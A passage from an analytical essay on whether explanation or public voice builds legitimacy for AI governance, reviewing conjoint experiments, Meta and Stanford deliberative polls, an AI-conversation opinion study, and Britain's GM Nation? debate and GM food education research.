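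However, this result depends on the range of effectiveness rates the researchers offered. The rates spanned 10 percentage points, so effectiveness could add up to 1.5 to an algorithm's utility. If the researchers had offered rates of 5%, 6% and 7%, and the value of a point had stayed the same, effectiveness could have added only 0.3, and transparency would have looked like the more important feature. The rate at which people trade one feature for the other is therefore more informative than saying that one of them matters most.

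I disagree with König and colleagues that the gains for which people gave up transparency and involvement were small. An increase from 5% to 9.5% nearly doubles the number of burglaries that the police anticipate. In the groups that saw high rates, transparency was worth as much to people as a gain of a little over 6 percentage points. For skin cancer, an increase from 85% to 91% would cut the number of missed cases from 15 in every 100 to 9. Someone could reasonably give up some transparency for that and still care a great deal about transparency.

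König and colleagues also warn that people might answer differently if an algorithm had harmed them, or if they disliked its decisions. Participants in the experiment considered a tool that would help catch burglars or find cancer, and didn't have to imagine being harmed by it, for example by living in a district that police kept visiting because of a faulty prediction. König and colleagues also cite research in which citizens cared little about performance when AI would take part in the highest levels of political decision-making, and wanted strong accountability or no AI at all. Frontier AI governance is probably closer to that case than to predicting burglaries.

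König and colleagues argue that robust accountability rules are needed because the public will probably not insist on them. This is a normative argument, so the popularity of effective but opaque algorithms does not count against it.

### Who should make the rules

Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain to choose between arrangements for governing their region, rather than between algorithms. Good results again mattered most, but democratic participation and a well-run process also made an arrangement more attractive, largely regardless of how good the results were.

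This counts against the stealth-democracy thesis, which implies that people lose interest in participation when government delivers good results. Participation mattered somewhat more when the governing body had a lot of formal authority. If the same holds for AI, people will probably want more of a say in a regulator that can block a model than in one that publishes guidance.

Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026), in *Designing for trust*, apply this approach to AI regulators. They note that most citizens lack the expertise and access to evaluate an AI system and must rely on someone else to do it. Trust in AI may therefore depend more on how people see the regulator than on how they see the AI system. In a conjoint experiment, they ask representative samples in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden which arrangement would regulate AI most effectively, varying which stakeholders take part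 and how. Their April 2026 conference abstract describes the design but reports no results.

The question in that experiment is about effectiveness, so a preference for involving stakeholders would suggest that people see giving affected groups a say as a way to get better regulation, as well as something owed to those groups. A preference for experts alone would be harder to interpret, because someone can think that experts regulate best and still believe that workers deserve a say.

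The largest recent conjoint experiment on AI rules tested views on authority, not participation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

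People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 12 points are an average over all pairs, including the roughly 43% in which both proposals had the same aim, so that feature could not affect the choice. If the whole gap came from the other 57%, the margin between safety and innovation in those pairs was 12 ÷ 0.57 = 21 points, or roughly 61% to 39%.

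That preference is clear but not overwhelming. People also chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the second. The order did not bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. But people evidently did not think hard about many of these choices, since a proposal's place on the screen influenced them about as much as whether it put safety first.

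Preferences also varied by country and by where AI was used. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to firms, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. On AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole had no clear preference between the two. Workers have the most obvious claim to take part in decisions in this area, but the experiment offered no option that included them, so respondents who trusted neither governments nor technology firms to write the rules for their workplace still had to choose one.

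Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in line with public preferences is more likely to be seen as legitimate and to last. If so, the American approach has a problem, because US respondents preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms. But a government could correct this by passing a strict safety law without consulting any affected group.

### Losing a vote after an interview

Elections depend on what political scientists call losers' consent, the losing side's acceptance of the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help produce it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants voted on three proposals: a $30-an-hour federal minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong priority for domestic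 over foreign job applicants. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

Participants did different things before they heard the result. Some had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, their work and their views on the three subjects. Some saw a chart that arranged the interviewees by their predicted support for the proposal. They could click on an interviewee to read about them and hear clips of them speaking, and they had to open three profiles from different parts of the range. Of the 181 participants, 42 had both the interview and the chart, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the chart and 47 had neither.

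The table gives the effect of each component on its own, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Seeing the chart | Giving the interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding how people reached the decision | +0.77 | no clear effect |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | no clear effect |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 | no clear effect |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |
| Sense of having learned about the topic | +0.93 | +0.47 |

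The evidence is weaker for the chart's two smallest effects, on willingness to comply and feeling heard, than for the others (p = 0.06 for each). The chart did not measurably change people's views of the proposals themselves.

This is close to a direct comparison between explanation and voice, and the result is some evidence against the claim that people need a voice. People who spoke at length in the interview felt heard, but they did not clearly become more trusting or more willing to comply. The chart showed people where others stood and why, which is a kind of explanation, and it had a large effect on trust. However, that explanation came from fellow citizens in their own words, and an official summary of the same opinions might not have worked nearly as well.

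The effects of the two components were also not additive. The chart raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview but by only 0.18 among those who had, a difference of 0.53. Fulay and colleagues suggest that having a voice through the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so they reacted worse when they lost.

Other explanations are possible. Each group had only about 45 people. At that size, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the interview could have raised trust by a useful amount without the researchers detecting it. The researchers also recruited the interviewees separately from the other participants, and people who agree to a long session and come back a week later may differ from those who don't.

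The interview was also a weak form of voice. Participants had none of the three parts of a recognised voice, which are standing, a right to a reply and influence on the result. The experiment therefore tested the effect of letting people speak at length without any of these, and many public consultations offer little more.

The researchers' interviews with 22 participants help explain the quantitative results. One person who had given an AI interview but not seen the chart said they would feel heard only if a proposal went their way, which is the bias that Esaiasson and colleagues describe. Another did not accept majority support as a reason and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Others asked for a chance to revise the proposals or vote again.

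The most troubling feature of the experiment is that the researchers fixed the result. They made sure everyone lost by choosing which profiles each person saw, so that average support on the chart matched the announced decision. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recordings convinced them that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the researchers had selected them to create an artificial majority. This was a legitimate way to study losing, but an authority could use the same method to win trust it did not deserve.

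### Asking for advice and then ignoring it

A minipublic raises a similar risk on a larger scale. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere used a survey experiment in Belgium to compare decisions that politicians made in the usual way with decisions that followed a minipublic. Compared with an ordinary decision, political support among the general public tended to be higher when the government adopted the minipublic's recommendations and was lower when it rejected them.

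This backfire effect makes consultation risky for an authority that cares only about support. Suppose, with invented figures, that adopting the advice raises support by 6 points and rejecting it lowers support by 9. The authority breaks even on average if it adopts the advice 60% of the time, because 0.60 × 6 = 0.40 × 9. On these figures, a company that expects to reject most of a citizens' panel's recommendations would lose support on average by convening one. It might still have moral reasons to consult the panel, but it would then also have moral reasons to take the advice seriously.

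Making the minipublic's decisions binding would avoid the problem, but people who do not take part may dislike that even more. In May 2019, researchers at the University of Stuttgart asked 167 students to rate different designs for a minipublic that would consider either a new home for asylum seekers or higher charges for waste disposal. The students liked binding decisions least of the four options for handling the minipublic's conclusions. They most liked recommendations that politicians and officials would process, followed by recommendations that would go to a referendum.

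This is consistent with Lafont's objection to giving minipublics the last word. The students also wanted other safeguards, preferring large groups, clear majorities, face-to-face discussion, and a mixture of citizens and officials. Choosing members by lot instead of letting them volunteer raised a design's rating by 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 7. That counts against the common practice of inviting whoever is interested, which in AI consultations would mainly attract people who already follow the subject.

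The students rated a minipublic more highly when it reached the decision they wanted, but its authority and size mattered more to them than the outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues would have predicted the reverse. The difference may come from the question, which asked the students how justified each scenario was, a judgment closer to legitimacy than to acceptance. The sample may also explain it. Most participants had a background in social science, about half already knew of such forums, and people who have studied democratic procedures probably care about them more than most.

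If the two findings hold together, people want a minipublic to advise, but they also punish a government that declines its advice. These attitudes can be consistent, since someone can reasonably think that elected politicians should make the final decision but should usually follow good advice from a fair sample of citizens. A sensible authority would use a minipublic only for questions on which it is willing to change its mind, say so beforehand, and publish its reasons whenever it rejects a recommendation. The responsiveness experiment gives some reason to expect that explaining a rejection would help, though least among people who had supported the recommendation.

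It may also help to give affected groups a voice after a decision. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out in *It's Not Over When It's Over* that researchers have concentrated on the arrangements that lead up to a decision, yet people have most reason to want a voice after they lose. The participants who asked Fulay and colleagues for another vote wanted such a voice, as did the many British respondents who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a right of appeal would make them more comfortable with AI. An AI regulator could, for example, set a fixed date to review a data centre's permit and include neighbours' complaints in the evidence.

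### The people missing from the experiments

Most of these experiments share a large weakness as evidence about affected groups. They ask members of the general public to imagine a process and how they would feel about it. Few study people who faced a serious loss and went through a real procedure. Lind, Kanfer and Earley put students through a procedure, but the students' potential losses were trivial. Fulay and colleagues' participants all had work experience and voted on employment policy, but no employer or government was going to act on the result.

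Experiments that ask people to imagine a loss could overstate or understate the value of a voice to people who face a real one. A respondent who reads that a minipublic considered her view may be satisfied because she has nothing to lose. A warehouse worker who learns that a robot will replace him next month may care only about the decision, and the experiments would then overstate the value of a voice. Or he may care much more than a respondent does about whether anyone listened, and they would then understate it. The research on employees is the closest to his situation, and it suggests that a fair procedure matters most when the news is bad. But employees usually have a continuing relationship with their employer, which the neighbours of a data centre do not have with its owner.

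A bigger sample of the general public would not solve this. Suppose that 2% of adults live close enough to a planned data centre to suffer from it. A national survey of 2,000 people, about the size of each country's sample in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, would include around 40 of them. If half the sample read a description with a recognised voice and half read one without, each half would include about 20 neighbours. The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect among the neighbours only if it were nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Even an effect that large would move the national average by less than 0.02 standard deviations, too little to notice. The researchers would then report that a voice makes no difference to the public, which could be true on average but badly wrong about the neighbours.

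## Deliberative events, in which people are both informed and heard

A deliberative poll gives people information and a chance to speak over the same weekend. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about a question if it had time to consider it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls. Several recent ones were about AI, and they let ordinary people explore the subject in much more depth than a survey experiment can.

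### How a deliberative poll works

Meta's October 2023 forum on AI chatbots is now old as evidence about public opinion, but it shows the method well. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, give figures for the participants and for a control group. The forum had six stages:

1. Sampling: the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and 5,476 said yes.
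2. First survey: people rated proposals about chatbots from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people to the event and put the other 1,502 in the control group.
3. Briefing: participants received background material with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. An advisory committee had vetted it.
4. Small groups: participants discussed the proposals by video. Software managed the queue to speak, prompted people who had said nothing and intervened if someone was uncivil.
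5. Questions to experts: each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.
6. Second survey: 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls rated the proposals again. The controls had received no briefing and attended nothing.

People may change their minds over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the event, so the organisers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. The table shows this calculation for two proposals. The participants' second ratings are calculated backwards from the published differences, so they are approximate.

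| Proposal | Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots should be able to use a user's emotional cues, if the user is informed (Spain) | Participants | 5.86 | 6.56 | +0.70 |
| | Controls | 5.93 | 6.02 | +0.09 |
| People should be able to use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person (Germany) | Participants | 3.16 | 3.05 | −0.11 |
| | Controls | 3.88 | 3.31 | −0.57 |

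In Spain, the estimated effect of the event is 0.61 points, which is the participants' change of 0.70 minus the control group's change of 0.09. Because the control group changed so little, subtracting its change makes little difference to the estimate.

In Germany, the participants' views also hardly changed, but the controls became more opposed, so the estimated effect of the event is an increase in support of about 0.45 points. That estimate is right if the participants' opposition would have grown as much as the controls' had they stayed at home. But the participants were more opposed to begin with, so their opposition may have had less room to grow.

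This problem affects most of the German results. Before the event, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals that the researchers compared. Chang and colleagues attribute eight changes of opinion to the German event. Five of these concern those 13 proposals, and in all five cases the gap between the groups was smaller afterwards. The gaps would also have shrunk if the first survey had exaggerated them by chance, so some of these effects may not be real.

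The two groups probably differed because people dropped out of them for different reasons. Only 39% of those invited gave up a weekend to attend the event, while 74% of the controls answered a second survey.

Across the four countries, the change in participants' opinions differed significantly from the change in the controls' opinions in 30 of 144 comparisons: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about seven out of 144. The forum therefore probably changed some opinions, but the four significant differences in the United States are not far above the two that chance would produce in 36 comparisons.

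### More favourable and more demanding

The most consistent changes in Meta's forum concerned whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service. Compared with the controls, participants became less willing to allow this if the user did not know about it, by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.49 in Spain and 0.60 in the United States. They became more willing to allow it if the user knew and could see and delete the history, by 0.57, 0.99 and 0.51 points respectively. The changes in Germany went in the same directions but could have been due to chance.

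Participants thus became more demanding about safeguards and more favourable to the feature once it had them. Averaging the two changes would have hidden both.

Participants also became more positive about AI itself. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by just over four points in Brazil and Germany. These are before-and-after figures for participants alone, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons above. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, by between 7 and 12 points. At a later Meta forum, AI use among Turkish participants rose from nearly 70% to 84%, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Some participants may have become more positive because the event led them to try a chatbot and they liked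 it, rather than because of the discussion.

Participants in the industry-wide forum on AI agents expressed a similar mixture of caution and conditional approval. AI agents are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for example by making a purchase. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum, which brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as industry partners. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing material.

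Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. But they were open to these uses if the agents had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as having to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. The Institute's summary gives no percentages, so we can't tell how many people agreed with each point or how far the event changed their views.

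Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the third event, an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI act. The act concerned algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment and housing, and did not focus on the generative models behind chatbots. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems.

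The poll had 202 participants from across the United States, with 273 controls, and 52 from Colorado, with 67 controls. The Lab's summary describes this design but doesn't report how opinions changed. With these sample sizes, the national comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, by the same calculation as for the Belgian experiments. The Colorado comparison could reliably detect only differences at least twice as large, so it would probably have missed a moderate change of opinion among the people who would live under the law.

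They never lived under the act. State legislators voted in May 2026 to replace it before it took effect, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

### Did anyone measure trust in the decider?

The published results of these events concern how AI should behave and what rules it should follow. Chang and colleagues also report what participants learned, and that they rated the event 8 out of 10 or higher. None of this measures whether they trusted Meta more or accepted its right to decide. A person can enjoy a weekend of discussion and still conclude that a regulator should make the decision instead of the company that paid for the event.

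Fishkin says that by involving the public in the forum on agents, "we're building trust". The Institute's summary includes no measure of trust in the six companies to support this. It does show what participants wanted before they would rely on an agent for riskier tasks. That is useful to a company that wants to become more trustworthy, but it concerns trust in a product rather than acceptance of its maker's decisions.

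One recent forum did ask about authority. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) lists "Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology?" among its guiding questions about AI devices such as smart glasses, which can also affect passers-by who never agreed to use them. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in both India and the United States strongly supported giving users control over data, but the two countries differed in how much oversight they wanted from governments and other institutions.

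These events also can't show whether deliberation makes people accept a decision they dislike, because no decision came before the researchers finished their surveys. To test that, an organiser would have to announce the company's or regulator's decision after the event, survey the participants and controls again, and look separately at the answers of those who had wanted a different decision.

### Separating learning from being heard

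Researchers who compare only participants with controls can't separate the effect of learning from that of being heard. Suppose that after an event 54% of participants accept a company's right to release a model, compared with 40% of controls (invented figures). The event as a whole has raised acceptance by 14 points. If a third group received only the briefing and 50% of them accepted the company's right, information would account for 10 of those points and everything else for 4. If only 42% did, the split would be 2 and 12. Researchers running an ordinary deliberative poll would see a 14-point rise in both cases, although the first result would favour explanation and the second would favour discussion.

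Justin Sandefur, Nancy Birdsall, James Fishkin and Mujobu Moyo compared information alone with information plus deliberation in a nationwide experiment in Tanzania. The AI events had no group that received information alone.

In New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues used another method to separate the effect of discussion from that of anything participants had read or heard before they arrived. Half of the participants discussed the expansion of the local airport first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, while the other half did the reverse. The researchers compared the two halves midway, when each had discussed only one subject. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which was already a well-known controversy, and a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which was not.

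If the same pattern holds for AI, deliberation should change views on audit details, which few people have thought about, more than views on AI companies, which many people already dislike. However, the New Haven experiment doesn't isolate the value of having a say, because its discussions also gave people new facts and arguments.

An American survey on AI comes close to supplying the missing group that was informed but not heard. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports the answers of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. They read briefings and the strongest arguments for and against several proposals, but did not discuss them with anyone. Experts from each side had reviewed the material. After reading it, 79% favoured mandatory government tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, and 78% favoured government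 audits. Support among Republicans was as high as among Democrats, or slightly higher.

According to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still supported the rules. Nobody measured their views before the briefing, and there was no control group, so the briefing may have raised or lowered support. Respondents also read a comparison with government requirements for testing new drugs, which probably made testing AI sound more reasonable.

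### Changing one's mind in conversation with a model

*DeliberationBench* tests more directly how much of the opinion change depends on other people. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls in the United States, on democratic reform, taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and chatbots. The chatbot proposals came from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. They then asked 4,088 Americans to rate some of the proposals from 0 to 10, talk to one of six AI models, and rate the proposals again.

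Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, talked to the model about the proposals they had rated, and the rest talked to it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views on at least one proposal.

Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, on both the chatbot proposals and those on American politics. The people who talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

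Nobody with any power over policy was listening in these conversations. Arguments and information may therefore explain much of how deliberative polls change policy opinions. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that facts accounted for most of the persuasion in conversations about conspiracy theories. But the participants could express themselves and the model responded to what they said, so a leaflet might have changed their opinions less.

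There are reasons not to push the comparison too far:

- Two processes can move opinion in the same direction by different routes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.
- The chatbot proposals are a weak standard. Only four of the 36 American comparisons in Meta's forum showed a clear difference between participants and controls, so much of the movement that the models appeared to match may have been chance. Random movement in the polls would, however, tend to hide a similarity more than create one.
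- People who discussed chatbots were discussing rules for chatbots with a chatbot. One of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, even came from Meta. The similar effects of the six models make a bias peculiar to one company less likely, but all of them came from AI developers, which may share an interest in looser rules.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in the deliberative polls but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03). Opinions in general became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after the conversations, though this increase was not clearly larger than among the people who talked about travel.

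Meeting people from the other party may have brought the two sides closer together. This would fit Fulay and colleagues' experiment, in which seeing and hearing other citizens raised trust in the process more clearly than giving an interview did. On this view, people at a deliberative event not only hear from the authority and speak to it but also hear from one another, which the contrast between explanation and voice leaves out. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies recruited different people years apart, and participants spent a weekend in one and ten minutes in the other.

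### Volunteers and their sponsors

Chang and colleagues are too confident when they call the participants in Meta's forum "highly representative" and say the results apply to the general population of each country. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and they had already volunteered for YouGov's panel. The researchers gave some answers more weight so that the sample matched the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot by October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

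The controls had also expressed interest in the event, so comparing them with the participants is fairer than comparing the participants with the whole public. The results show roughly how deliberation affects people who want to deliberate. They are much weaker evidence about people who would refuse to attend, who may include those who distrust AI companies most.

Sponsors can also influence the results through the choice of questions. Balanced briefings and critical experts help participants think only about the subjects on the agenda. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum were asked whether chatbots should be humanlike, offensive or available for romance, but not whether Meta should release them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" among that forum's guiding questions. Someone who saw no value in agents, or who expected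 one to take her job, would have had to object to the question to say so.

*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues for these events from the organisers' side. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, objects that small groups often write the rules for AI behind closed doors. A deliberative poll does include other people, but it gives them only a limited form of the three parts of a recognised voice. Participants have standing because Meta has invited them and set the topic. Meta promises periodic updates on how each forum affects its decisions, which resembles a duty to reply, though a self-imposed one. Influence is the weakest part. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the 2023 forum as a way to complement the input the company gets from experts and others, so the participants were advisers.

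Affected groups may also be missing from the sample. The 52 Coloradans who discussed algorithms in housing and employment may not have included anyone whom an algorithm had turned down for a flat or a job. An organiser could invite such people, but the group would then no longer show what the general public would think.

### The people who were not there

Even a large rise in trust among a few hundred participants would not alone raise trust among the rest of the public. Lafont's objection to minipublics also applies, since participants who change their minds become less like the rest of the public.

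Larger exercises have a discouraging record. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that assemblies chosen by lot have not worked well in practice, and cites France, where President Macron's deliberative assemblies appear to have failed as a response to public disaffection. France is a single case, and its assemblies had to address discontent with a whole political system. A panel on one company's chatbot would have an easier task, but would attract much less attention.

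Another possibility is to involve far more people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has speculated that AI could help large parts of the population take part in a series of minipublics. Software already moderates Stanford's small groups, so cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Getting people to take part is harder. A third of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's forum said they were interested, which is more than the stealth-democracy thesis might suggest, but most of those invited did not attend the weekend.

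## The record of GM crops, nuclear waste and wind farms

The deliberative events about AI ended before any decision. But governments have argued with their publics about genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear waste and wind farms for decades, and we know the outcome of many of those disputes. This evidence is harder to interpret than experimental evidence because nobody randomly assigned countries or villages to a procedure.

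### Britain's debate on GM crops

The British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops, in the summer of 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, by the debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), describes how it came about. Campaigners had attacked trial crops, and an advisory commission had told ministers to open up the decision on growing GM crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, promised a "genuine, balanced discussion" and said the government would listen.

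Over six weeks, around 20,000 people took part in more than 600 open meetings, and the organisers received over 36,000 feedback forms. People who go to such meetings usually have strong views already, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who reflected a broad cross-section of the population. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject using official material and anything else they could find, and then met again.

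Learning more about GM crops did not win the 77 over, contrary to what the deficit model predicts. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports the debate steering board's finding that they became more willing to believe in medical benefits and benefits for developing countries, but more worried about all the commonly mentioned risks. They also became more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health.

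This evidence is limited. Even a random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The organisers called the groups a "control" on the open meetings, but no comparable group went without information, so we can't tell how far opinion would have moved without it. Many participants also relied on second-hand reports of research, often from interested parties. But people normally learn about a controversy this way, and an AI company can't control what else the readers of its system card look up.

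Participants very much wanted information, as long as it came from someone they trusted. They asked for a body of facts "accepted by all organisations and interests", and they distrusted any research that GM companies had funded. Many suspected that the government had already made up its mind and was using the debate to hide this.

The open meetings exaggerated the public's hostility. Just over half of the active participants did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes a survey immediately after the debate in which 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The questions were different, but Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) put equivalent questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people. Their paper, *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, similarly concluded that the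 forms did not fully represent British opinion, which combined outright opposition with a lot of ambivalence.

The industry went further, McCarthy reported, claiming that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim. A consultation open to anyone will always be vulnerable to this charge, and an authority that dislikes the result can use the charge as an excuse to dismiss it.

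### What the government did

Beckett gave her answer to Parliament in March 2004. She opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested, and agreed in principle to one GM maize, subject to conditions. Her main reasons came from large field trials that had measured the effects on farmland wildlife. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the opposition's spokesman asked what the point of the debate had been, since it had found 90% of the public against commercial growing. (That figure describes, at most, the people who took part.) Beckett replied that nobody had intended the debate to be a referendum.

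GM Nation? did fairly well on two of the three standards for a recognised voice, since anyone could speak and the minister replied in public, with reasons. Its influence was much less clear. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* says that the debate had no agreed link to government policy, which contributed to participants' cynicism. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, later told the Open University that the government had kept the exercise small because it "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". A former minister may hold a grievance, but the evaluators also found serious problems. In *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) attribute these to shortages of time and money, political pressure, and a lack of expertise in designing such events.

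The opponents still got most of what they wanted. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, gave up its plans to do so three weeks after Beckett's statement. Bayer said that the government's conditions, whose details were still unknown, would cause another open-ended delay and make the crop unprofitable. Some of the measures Beckett announced, such as compulsory rules for growing GM and non-GM crops in the same area, matched the caution people had expressed. But they also followed expert advice, so the debate may have changed very little.

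It is therefore hard to say whether GM Nation? earned the government any legitimacy. People in every part of the debate said they were glad it had happened, although many expected ministers to ignore it. Pidgeon (2004) presented survey results in which 77% of the public thought such debates would be useful for other new technologies, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. This evidence does not show whether people who disliked the decision on maize accepted the government's right to make it.

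*STS and democracy co-produced?*, by Pallett and Chilvers, traces Britain's continued use of public participation. From 2004, a government-funded body called Sciencewise supported more than 30 public dialogues on scientific questions. Some had a traceable effect on policy, including the decision to allow "three-parent" children in limited circumstances. Sciencewise's standard method was to recruit people who knew and cared little about the subject beforehand. This prevents campaigners from dominating the discussions, but it also tends to exclude the people with the most at stake. One academic involved in the programme pointed out that patient groups were getting involved in medical research whether or not anyone invited them.

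### Lessons that made people friendlier to GM food

The best evidence for the deficit model also comes from GM food. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) first found that, in a sample of 677 Americans, people who knew more about GM technology had more favourable attitudes to GM food, even after controlling for general scientific knowledge, religion, politics and a dozen or so other characteristics. The same was true in smaller samples from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. But a preference for natural food predicted attitudes much more strongly than knowledge did (standardised coefficients of −0.50 and 0.22).

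They then randomly assigned American undergraduates to one of two sets of short online lessons, taken once a week for three weeks. One set covered genes, DNA and how scientists modify them, and the other covered nutrition and metabolism. The students answered the same questions about GM food a week before the lessons began and a week after they ended. The last column of the table subtracts the change in the nutrition group from the change in the GM group.

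| Average score | GM lessons | Nutrition lessons | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 → 5.06 | 4.52 → 4.55 | +0.43 |
| Belief that GM food is risky | 3.67 → 3.07 | 3.64 → 3.52 | −0.48 |
| Correct answers about GM, out of 14 | 4.77 → 6.32 | 4.48 → 5.20 | +0.83 |

By the end, the two groups' attitudes differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a respectable effect for about an hour of teaching. The students who took the GM lessons were also more willing to eat specific GM foods. There was no sign that the lessons worked less well on students who started out hostile.

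McPhetres and colleagues think the lessons worked partly because they did not try to persuade anyone. The material contained no claim that GM food was safe, and it encouraged students to make up their own minds. In earlier studies, telling people about low risks and large benefits had polarised opinion. If this is right, a company should describe how it tests a model and leave out claims about how seriously it takes safety. But the experiment did not include a persuasive version of the lessons, so the comparison depends on older studies of different people.

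The sample was 160 students who took part for course credit, and most people will never sit through three lessons on a technology they distrust. The students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since they answered questions about GM food before and after the lessons. The improvement in their attitudes seems rather large given that, on average, they answered less than one more question correctly.

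The outcome measured is also narrower than legitimacy. The lessons explained how the technology works, the first of the three things an authority might explain. The students rated the food, but not their trust in the companies that sell it or the officials who approve it. An essay in Boston Review argues that public distrust of science is often about money and politics rather than competence, and a lesson on DNA does not address those concerns.

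### Opponents who think they know a lot

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, by Fernbach, Light and colleagues, gives some further support to the case for explanation but also raises a practical problem. The researchers asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food, how well they thought they understood it, and whether 15 scientific statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms," were true.

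The strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest. Each extra point of opposition, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with a quiz score 1.35 points lower and self-rated understanding 0.26 points higher. Between the mildest and the strongest opponents, quiz scores therefore fell by about 8 points on a scale from −45 to 45, while self-rated understanding rose by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. In France and Germany, strong opponents also rated their understanding more highly, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance.

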